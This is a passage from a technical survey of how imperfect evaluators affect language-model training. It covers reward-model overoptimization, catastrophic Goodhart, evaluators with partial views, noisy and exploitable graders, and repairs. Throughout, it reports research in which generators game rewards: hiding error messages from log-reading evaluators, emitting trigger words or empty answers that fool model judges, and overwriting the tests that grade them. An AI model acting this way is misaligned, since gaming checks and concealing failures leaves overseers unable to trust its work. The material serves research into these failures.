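In this model, if $\rho$ is positive, the winner's true quality rises on average as N grows, because a larger N raises the expected maximum score and a fixed share of that rise reflects true quality. The winning score also exaggerates the winner's quality by more as N grows. A poor evaluator needs more samples, and therefore more computing power, to reach the same quality. For large N, matching what a perfect evaluator achieves with N samples takes approximately $N^{1/\rho^2}$ samples. At $\rho$ = 0.5 this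 would mean 65,536 samples to match 16, but the approximation is poor for small N and the exact formula gives a little under 3,000.

The correlation can mislead in practice because it describes all the outputs, while selection depends on the few with the highest scores. Reddy M and Karmakar found that, outside the normal model, the formula overestimated some results and underestimated others. An artificial grader with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of a perfect evaluator's result, while some language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 0.74 because they ranked the best outputs well. A correlation based on ranks predicted these judges' results much better than the ordinary correlation did.

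Selecting from more samples can lower quality if the evaluator makes a systematic error. Suppose that one output in 1,000 has a feature that always earns it a score five standard deviations above average from the evaluator with $\rho$ = 0.5, although its quality is two standard deviations below average. The correlation falls only from 0.50 to 0.48. The expected quality of the highest-scoring output is 0.84 with 16 samples, which rarely include such an output, and 0.94 with 100. With 1,000 samples, at least one such output is present 63% of the time, and expected quality falls to −0.67, worse than picking an output at random, even though the highest score keeps rising. A developer who tested the evaluator on 16 or 100 samples at a time would see an improvement and might well conclude that more selection would be better.

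### Heavy-tailed error

Quality can also fall back when no feature marks out bad outputs, if the evaluator occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. How true quality changes as the proxy reward gets very high depends on the error's *tail*, which is how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as the error gets bigger. The tail is *light* if that probability shrinks at least exponentially fast, as in a bell curve, and *heavy* if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

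Suppose an output's score is its quality plus the evaluator's error, and that the two are independent and follow identical bell curves centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If an output scores 10, the most likely explanation is a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because two values of 5 are far more probable than one of 10 and one of 0. A very high score therefore still indicates very high quality. If instead the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^3$ for large $x$, an error above 10 has a probability of one in 1,000, while a quality of 10 remains practically impossible. Nearly all outputs that score 10 are then of ordinary quality with a large error.

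Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both cases. If the error is independent of quality and sufficiently light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the score required for acceptance increases. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality eventually returns to what it was without any selection. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

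A KL penalty may not prevent a generator from exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, some generator has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. This generator behaves like the starting model almost all the time and produces extremely high-scoring outputs just often enough to raise the average.

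With the $1/x^3$ tail, suppose the generator produces outputs scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases. These outputs add at least 10 to the average reward, while the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15. If the generator instead produces outputs scoring above a million in one case in 100,000, they still add at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. This does not work with a light tail. If the chance of a score above $x$ were $e^{-x}$, outputs scoring above 1,000 would be so rare in the starting model that producing them 1% of the time would require a divergence of almost 10. Producing even higher scores proportionally less often would not reduce the divergence.

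Other penalties penalise a generator more heavily for making rare outputs common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large changes in probability. With one common version, the penalty would be about 11.5 for the first move above and 18.4 for the second, so the more extreme strategy would get the larger penalty. The paper proves that capping Rényi divergence limits how far the proxy reward can rise, for a class of reward tails that includes some heavy ones. The guarantee covers only the size of the proxy reward, which a generator can still raise by modest amounts without improving its outputs.

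Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found the distributions of their rewards mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A better search might have found sequences that scored even higher, and the tail of the rewards is only indirect evidence about the tail of the errors. However, a grader that can only pass or fail cannot make an enormous error, and a developer can cap other rewards, though a cap has a drawback when large values are real, as with the profits of a trading program. The theorem also shows only that the bad generator exists. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training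 with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence than to find that generator.

Their guarantee for light tails is also of limited use, because it requires the error to be independent of quality. In their counterexample, the evaluator is right on average at every level of quality, but makes errors only on middling outputs, those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs that the evaluator happened to overrate, so selecting more strongly for high scores still produces middling outputs. An evaluator who recognises excellent and terrible work but guesses about the rest would behave like this.

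Earlier experiments found that quality eventually declines when developers optimise hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues measured light tails, so they suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality. Systematic error is therefore a more plausible cause of such declines than heavy tails, though heavy tails could matter for future sources of reward.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

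The results above take the evaluator's errors as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives them from the fact that the evaluator sees only part of what the generator did. The evaluator in this model is otherwise close to ideal. They know what they want, understand what they see, and choose between two attempts according to the Bradley-Terry formula. When they see only a log file or a camera image, they consider what might have produced it and judge by the average value of the possibilities.

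Let $s$ be what actually happened, $G(s)$ its true value and $O(s)$ what the evaluator sees of it. Let $B(s' \mid O(s))$ be the probability that the evaluator assigns to $s'$ after seeing $O(s)$. The apparent value of what happened is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, learns this apparent value up to a constant and trains the generator to maximise it. They assume that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

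Suppose one generator has the highest true value, another has the highest apparent value, and neither is best by both standards. The second then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the first, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. For example, if the first has a true value of 10 and an apparent value of 7, and the second has 8 and 9, the difference rises from −3 to +1. This difference equals the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a generator minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the second generator more, underestimate it less, or both.

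Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*, because the generator benefits from looking better than it is. They call the decrease in underestimation *overjustification*, because the generator gives up true value to show the evaluator that its work is good. They prove that the generator with the highest apparent value must do at least one of these. The robot that only appeared to grasp objects would be an example of deceptive inflation.

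One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know about it. An evaluator who sees nothing in the log about the installation may think it equally likely that the agent hid a failure, worth −6, or never tried, worth 0. The evaluator then scores the log at −3. Hiding the error scores two points higher than showing it, although it is really one point worse, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. Training stops rewarding this only if the evaluator believes that more than five in six such logs conceal a failure.

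Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always solve the problem. In another example, successful installations leave no message unless the agent requests a detailed log, which the evaluator finds tedious to read. A quiet success is worth 5, a success with a detailed log 4, and doing nothing 0. If the evaluator thinks that only one silent log in ten comes from a success, they value silence at 0.5, and the agent learns to produce detailed logs even though a quiet success is worth more. If they think nine in ten do, they value silence at 4.5, and the agent does best by installing nothing, which also leaves a silent log and avoids the risk of an error message.

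An evaluator who knew exactly how the generator behaves and reasoned perfectly from that would judge correctly on average. This is unrealistic during training because the generator's behaviour keeps changing. Lang and colleagues therefore ask whether the developer could instead correct for the evaluator's limited view. A developer who knows what the evaluator believes after every possible observation can work backwards from the evaluator's choices to the true values.

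The evaluator's choices only sometimes contain enough information for this correction. The developer learns only averages over the events that the evaluator considers possible, so two sets of true values with the same averages produce the same choices. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the hiding command, so the developer cannot tell from the choices whether the evaluator values these two successes equally. A developer who guesses wrong may reward hiding. In the example with detailed logs, the ambiguity disappears because the true value must be a sum of the values of individual states. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated cases in which standard RLHF led to bad behaviour, and it led to the best behaviour in three.

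They also prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values. But nobody has such a list of beliefs for a real person, and people reading a long log do not assign probabilities to everything that could have happened. The model also leaves out evaluators who see everything but don't understand it or have no time to read it. The theorem compares only perfectly optimised generators, and does not establish how large the loss is or how soon it appears. A generator that is still poor at its task may improve in both appearance and reality for a long time before the two diverge.

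## Controlled experiments with automatic graders

A developer who trains a model on human verdicts can count how many outputs people approve but usually cannot measure how good those outputs are. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing a task whose right answers they know, or by treating one fixed grader as correct. They train the generator on a worse grader and use the known answers or the fixed grader only to measure quality. If the worse grader's scores rise while measured quality does not, the generator is exploiting the worse grader's errors. When the experimenters have built those errors into the grader, they also know which ones to look for.

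### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design to find out how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before the outputs get worse. Collecting enough human verdicts to draw smooth curves would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. This *gold* model always preferred whichever of two outputs it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of these comparisons to predict the gold model's choices. They then optimised a GPT-3 generator against each small model, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

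As optimisation continued, the small models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and its starting model. Two simple curves describe the average gold score, measured from the starting model's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

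Each method has its own α and β. A larger α means that outputs improve faster at first, and a larger β means that the improvement reverses sooner. (The second curve cannot hold very close to $d$ = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence for best-of-N is about $\log N - 1$, if the gold score peaked at 1,000 samples, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at $e$ times that distance. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On this curve, a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would have lost the whole gain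 by about step 2,700.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then successfully predicted the scores with up to 60,000 samples.

Larger reward models moved the turning point to a higher divergence and raised the peak. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the reward model's size, so the benefit came from a smaller β. Small changes in β have a large effect. For example, if β starts at a third of α and falls by one seventh, the peak moves from a divergence of about 55 to about 148 and becomes 41% higher.

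More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but showing a model the same comparisons four times did not.

In this study, a generator with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so the more capable generator did not find the reward model's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they warn that their curves may break down for models capable enough to manipulate the grader deliberately.

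A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It ended the run at a smaller divergence but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings. Fresh labels look more promising in theory, though Gao and colleagues derived their benefit without testing it. If a developer divides the same distance among $k$ rounds, training a new reward model for each, and every round follows the same curve from its beginning, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. At the distance where a single run peaks, four rounds would then score about 2.4 times as high as one.

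Random errors that follow a bell curve cannot explain why the gold score fell, because with such errors quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs becoming unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

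The gold model makes mistakes too. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best-scoring answer out of 10 was a sponge, which is right, and the best-scoring answer out of 30,000 was a pothole. The gold model gave the pothole the higher score. The experiment treats such mistakes as correct, so the curves don't measure any harm from labels differing from what people want.

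*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to methods that train the generator directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the standard, the reinforcement-learning curve also fit these methods, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach grew very slowly, in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. At that rate, going from 60,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises that score about 78% as much as going from 600 to 3,000, but requires a hundred times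 as many new comparisons.

For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The trend held when the experimenters added enough noise that a third of the labels contradicted the gold model. Aouad and colleagues also use a simplified mathematical model to derive a rule that developers should let the permitted KL divergence grow in proportion to $\log M$. They only selected and reweighted existing samples, so nobody has yet checked the rule by training a generator.

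### Random errors in an exact grader

Arithmetic offers a better standard than a gold model, because a program can compute the right answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their grader made only the errors they built into it, and each run lasted 500 steps. They then tested the models on 500 new sums.

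| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B: % correct | OLMo3-7B: % correct |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
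| Passes any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did little harm to Qwen, even at a rate of 50%. They harmed OLMo more, especially when the grader marked half of its correct answers wrong. In theory, such errors only slow training, so OLMo might have caught up in a longer run.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs, using three tests for each problem. They reversed every test result in a chosen share of the groups of answers. Qwen3 8B scored 48.7% before training, on a measure based on the share of tests passed, and 89.0% after training with correct results. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the trained score by less than one percentage point and reversing 30% lowered it by two, but at 40% and above the score dropped substantially. The uncertainty is larger than the smaller losses;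 at 20%, for example, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing the grades of individual answers did more damage than reversing the same share of whole groups. With 10% of individual grades reversed, Qwen3 8B ended at 86.3%, against 88.3% with 10% of whole groups reversed and 88.4% with none. The 86.3% figure comes from only two runs, but the arithmetic of GRPO suggests why the difference might be real. If all four answers to a question are right, a correct grader gives them equal rewards, and the generator learns nothing from the group. Reversing all four grades keeps the rewards equal, but reversing one gives that answer a weight of −1.73 and the others +0.58, so the generator learns to avoid a right answer. Groups with four right answers become more common as the generator improves.

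Results in mathematics vary more, according to Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of grader errors. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. At that rate $J$, the pass rate for right answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones, was still 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes, with a KL penalty and without *clipping*, a limit on how far one training step can change an output's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about six points, so some of the damage came from the training method.

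False positives did more harm than false negatives in Rad and colleagues' experiments on code. At $J$ = 0.3, the generator scored 16.0% when the grader's errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6% when they were mostly false positives, compared with 20.8% with correct grading. This fits their equation, which predicts that false positives do more harm when right answers are rare. When the generator is usually right, the equation predicts that false negatives do more harm. OLMo's results in the table match this prediction, but Qwen's small losses show the opposite pattern.

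### The dispute over random rewards

A reward that ignores the answer has a $J$ of zero, so training on it should not improve a model. Yet when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi compare three explanations for the gain from random rewards.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. On average, random rewards raise an output's probability as often as they lower it, but clipping limits the increases and decreases unequally, and the net effect favours habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math has a habit of reasoning in a code-like style, which helps it in mathematics. Llama and OLMo2 models, which had different habits, improved little or got worse.

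Wu and colleagues suspect that the test problems were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest 54.60% of the time, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The gain from random rewards also largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition, which supports this explanation. But memorisation does not explain why random rewards would bring out memorised answers, so clipping may still play a part.

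Chen and colleagues calculate that the effect of clipping is too small for a model to learn anything from it. They report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and think the strength of the starting model matters. The three teams used different models, prompts and clipping, and nobody has settled why random rewards can produce gains.

For now, high scores after training with a bad grader are weak evidence that the model learned anything from the grader. This affects much of the field, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a generator use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters. The decimal sums are safer from this objection because a program generates new ones for every run, so a model cannot have memorised them.

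### Trigger words

The last two rows of the table cover graders that passed any output containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", both models improved at first but levelled off well below the accuracy they reached with an exact grader. When it was "python", Qwen's accuracy fell from about 20.6% to 0.6%. Qwen also rarely found the right answer even with 16 attempts per sum. The share of sums it got right at least once fell from 86.2% before training to 4.0% after.

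The outputs explain the difference. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then solved the problem as before. Once nearly every output contained the word, it had nothing more to learn. A model rewarded for "python" began writing Python code, which it could not run, and made up the result. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Training had rewarded this faulty method along with the word.

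Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call *conditional advantage*. They take the weights that an exact grader would have given to a group of answers and average them over the answers that contain the trigger. Right answers have positive weights and wrong answers have negative ones, so the conditional advantage is positive if the trigger is more common in right answers than in wrong ones, and negative if it is less common.

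They tested this on OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases, training a separate model to exploit each. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of outputs at the start and had a conditional advantage of +0.27. The model trained on it ended at 68% correct. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model trained on it learned to repeat its instructions, which contained the phrase, and ended at 2% correct.

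"Let me verify" had almost the same value, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs, and the model never learned to exploit it. The model ended at 89%, about as good as with an exact grader. Right answers seldom contained the phrase, so it disappeared as they became more common, before the false reward could make it spread. A twofold difference in frequency therefore separated this run from the one that collapsed. There was only one run per phrase, so the boundary between the two outcomes is uncertain, but it would be hard for a developer to predict whether a given error would cause collapse.

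Models did not exploit two other false positives either. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so it never received the false reward. In another experiment, the grader passed outputs containing "python" only half the time, and training went almost as well as with an exact grader. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity is calculated from an exact grader's verdicts and does not depend on how often the grader gives the false reward.

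A more likely explanation is that a right answer always passes, while one containing "python" passes only half the time. At the start, when about one answer in five was right, writing "python" would have earned more reward on average, so the generator must have learned to calculate before it could pick up the habit. This explanation fits a run in which the word worked 80% of the time, where Qwen began to collapse, then recovered after about 100 steps and ended with moderate accuracy.

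The number of errors a grader makes at the start poorly predicts how training will go. Egashira and colleagues used one grader that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one, and training reached a plateau. When they changed it to accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors but training went worse, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low.

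Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because the generator could learn to avoid them. One grader failed every answer in English, and at first almost all the answers were in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned to do the sums. OLMo instead inserted repeated English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its output, which also worked. However, if a grader fails every answer on some subject, the generator can't avoid the false negatives and gets no reward there.

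### Judges that approve empty answers

The errors in the experiments so far were artificial, but model judges make similar errors without any being added. Zhao and colleagues submitted single symbols and stock opening phrases in place of answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B approved these 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. The rates were 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. When the experimenters trained a generator using one such judge, 94.26% of the generator's outputs became "Thought Process:".

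Li and colleagues found that a generator can also learn during training, without being shown, that empty outputs are enough to satisfy the judge. In five of ten runs on mathematics problems, performance collapsed, mostly because the generator started submitting empty outputs. This behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. The other five runs used the same judge and task, so whether a generator finds a judge's error depends partly on chance.

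Li and colleagues also searched for more such tricks among the words the judge itself was likely to write. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and test set, they found some that the judge wrongly approved more than 90% of the time. Those figures are an upper bound. Adding realistic phrases to wrong answers fooled Llama-based judges between 27.5% and 58% of the time, and judges based on Qwen and Gemma at most 23% of the time.

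How a judge gives its verdict seems to affect how easily it is fooled. Huang and colleagues compared judges that write their verdicts as text with judges that only output a classification. Simple patterns fooled the text-writing judges up to 77.9% of the time, while the classifiers were robust. A generator trained on a fine-tuned text-writing judge appeared to improve normally until about step 450, when the judge's scores and the true scores began to diverge.

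Grading programs with fixed rules can also have exploitable errors. Helff and colleagues gave generators puzzles that required working out a general rule from labelled examples. The grading program checked only whether the proposed rule gave the right labels, so generators learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Its training reward and true score diverged from about step 250.

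Some naturally occurring grader errors remain harmless during training. Zhang trained a model on programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs pass. These missed faults raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20 points. The model did not produce more of the faulty programs that passed over 800 training steps.

A generator's earlier training can also affect what it exploits. Khalifa and colleagues let models overwrite the tests that graded them. Only two of eight models learned to do this from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained six models on worked examples written by another model. About 1.2% of the examples contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not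 at all.

Another difficulty is that the judge that sets the standard can also be fooled. Liu and colleagues trained generators on model judges and used a stronger judge as the standard. The generators could exploit judges of every size that gave verdicts without reasoning first. When the judges did reason first, the generators learned outputs that fooled the stronger judge too, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Scores from both the training judge and the stronger judge would have suggested success. Experimenters can rule out this error when the task is arithmetic, but not when it is essay writing.

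### When an imperfect grader is good enough

Plesner and colleagues conclude that imperfect graders can support effective training, while Egashira and colleagues report that training on a single exploitable word can destroy a model's ability to do the task. Both results can be right because they concern different errors. Plesner and colleagues chose anew which results to reverse each time a question appeared, so the generator had no pattern to learn. They say their experiments do not represent graders with lasting blind spots.

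Qwen3 8B was also trained with two model judges, whose errors were natural. With the larger judge, which had 30 billion parameters, it reached a best score of 87.1%, against 90.0% with real tests. With the smaller judge, which had 4 billion, it reached 70.4%, far worse than with 30% of the groups reversed. Each judge was used in one run, and the judges differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made.

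Other evidence suggests that the kind of error was at least partly responsible. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Yan and colleagues in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the generator worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. A grader that reverses 20% of groups at random is right 80% of the time, and training with one lowered the score of Plesner and colleagues' model by less than a point. The tasks differed, but the judges' errors did much more harm at a similar rate, so they were probably not random.

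Plausible mistakes in an answer key do intermediate damage. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones that the generator itself had given. Replacing a tenth of the correct answers lowered the average across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. About a sixth of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right. With such a key, the grader rewards particular mistakes on particular questions, and no single phrase earns reward on all of them. Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive, which is fair for mistakes like these but not for random reversals.

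A grader can also miss more errors as the generator improves. In tests outside reinforcement learning, Zhou and colleagues gave a model judge answers from weaker and stronger generators, without reference answers. As the generators got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%. To know how good a grader is, a developer has to keep measuring it on the generator's latest outputs.

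### Repairs

**Correcting the gradient.** Cai and colleagues' corrections adjust the training signal for known error rates, and the simpler one needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of about 10% of the rejected answers. Suppose a checking program passes 600 of 1,000 answers, and the language model approves 5 of the 40 rejected answers it rechecks. That implies about 50 wrongful rejections among all 400, so the program rejects about 50 of 650 right answers, or 7.7%.

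Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader wrongly rejected certain formats. The gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checking programs. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates from a set of labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points with reward models. Cai and colleagues tested mainly in mathematics, and three of the four models they trained are Qwen models or derived from one.

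The correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even when they supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested it on exploitable false positives. It would probably not help there, because an output that contains a trigger word still passes, and the correction gives every pass the same corrected value.

**A second grader for rejected answers.** One audit of 226,000 answers rejected by checking programs found that 38.5% were correct. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the answers a program has rejected. It raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues similarly combined a checking program with a model, which raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%.

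Both teams tested their second graders on the false negatives that checking programs naturally produce. These graders can only turn rejections into passes, so they cannot remove false positives and may add some. For example, a program would reject an empty answer, but the model judge that then reviews it might approve it. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported how often TinyV approves wrong answers.

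A more accurate grader does not necessarily produce a much more accurate generator. xVerify is far more accurate than a standard checking program at classifying answers, but training with it gained only 0.8 points.

**Training the judge on discovered tricks.** Li and colleagues collected the words and symbols that fooled their judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few collapsed runs had accounted for most of the errors. False positives had caused eight collapses across two sets of problems, and none of these happened again after the fine-tuning.

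This is the most direct evidence of a repair for exploitable errors, but it comes from a single pairing of generator and judge. The repair was also incomplete, since a new search found other tokens that fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The generator had not found these during training, though a longer run or a more capable generator might. Zhao and colleagues tried a method that needs no search, training their judge to reject answers cut off after the opening words. This reduced the rate of wrongful approvals on their own list of tricks to 0.1%, but they did not train a generator against the improved judge.

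**Periodic access to a trusted check.** A developer may be able to use an accurate evaluator for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching between a faulty grader and an exact one. With the faulty graders that had caused plateaus, training was slower but mostly recovered when the exact grader was used on one step in ten. With "python", the grader that had caused collapse, the same schedule only delayed the collapse, and preventing it took the exact grader on every second step.

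Even when this worked, the generator usually kept producing the trigger, but it learned to solve the problem as well. The faulty grader then gave every answer the same passing reward, so the generator learned only from the exact grader's steps. This explains why one exact step in ten could be enough when the trigger did not interfere with the arithmetic. Writing made-up Python did interfere, so the exact grader's steps had to undo the damage as fast as the faulty grader's steps caused it.

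Only seven of the surveyed studies tested any defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Many errors are easier to remove at their source. Of the remedies Zhu and Kang tried, only rechecking the answer key worked. Zhang found that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongful passes on his programming problems. He also found that 16 sample programs per problem were enough to predict where wrongful passes would occur. Such repairs require someone who can recognise a wrong answer when they look for one.

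## Evaluators no more accurate than the model they judge

Suppose a generator is right 70% of the time, and a judge's verdicts on its answers are also right 70% of the time. If the two make mistakes independently, the judge correctly approves 49% of all answers (0.7 × 0.7) and wrongly approves another 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so about 84% of the approved answers are right. So a judge no more accurate than the generator can still pick out better answers. But if the judge checks each answer by solving the problem itself, and makes exactly the same mistakes as the generator, it approves every answer. Its verdicts are still right 70% of the time, because 70% of the answers are right, but they don't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

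Between these extremes, let φ be the correlation between the generator's mistakes and the judge's, with 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones. Both err on the same answer with probability 0.09 + 0.21φ. $J$, the pass rate for right answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones, works out as

$$J = 0.4\,(1-\varphi)$$

Shared mistakes therefore weaken the learning signal even though neither model has become less accurate.

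### How many trusted labels a judge can replace

To estimate a new model's accuracy, a developer can have experts mark a few answers and a judge mark thousands. Suppose the judge approves 80% of the full set, but on the answers the experts marked, it approves 78% and they approve 70%. The judge overrates the model by about 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 72%. Statisticians call this correction debiasing. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model, no debiasing method can cut the number of expert marks needed by more than half, however many answers the judge marks.

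The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the trusted ones. Dorner and colleagues show that even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, no unbiased method can make $n$ trusted labels worth more than $n/(1-\rho^2)$ trusted labels used alone. They also show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model.

An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model and a judge are each right 95 times in 100. The judge is most useful if it catches all five wrong answers, so that its five mistakes are all rejections of right answers. Every answer it approves is then right, and each of the ten it rejects has a 50% chance of being right, which only a trusted label can settle. The remaining variance is 0.025, compared with 0.0475 without the judge, so each trusted label is worth 1.9 labels used without the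 judge. This figure approaches two as the accuracy of the model and judge approaches 100%. For the 70% model above, it is 1.4 in the best case and 1.16 if the judge's mistakes are independent of the model's.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, pass-or-fail verdicts saved less than half the labels except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. If judging is easier and the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The theorem also assumes that the developer chooses at random which answers get a trusted label, although a more careful choice rarely helped much in the experiments.

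Without debiasing, a judge can rank models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose the judge's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. A model that gives the same answers as the judge scores 100. A model that corrects ten of the judge's mistakes and otherwise gives the same answers scores 90, and a perfect model scores 80.

The limit applies to measuring a model, but a developer can still train on verdicts that badly misstate the generator's overall accuracy, provided that right answers pass more often than wrong ones. The reversed ranking also affects training, because a generator graded with that answer key would lose reward whenever it avoided one of the judge's mistakes.

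### Judges that make the same mistakes

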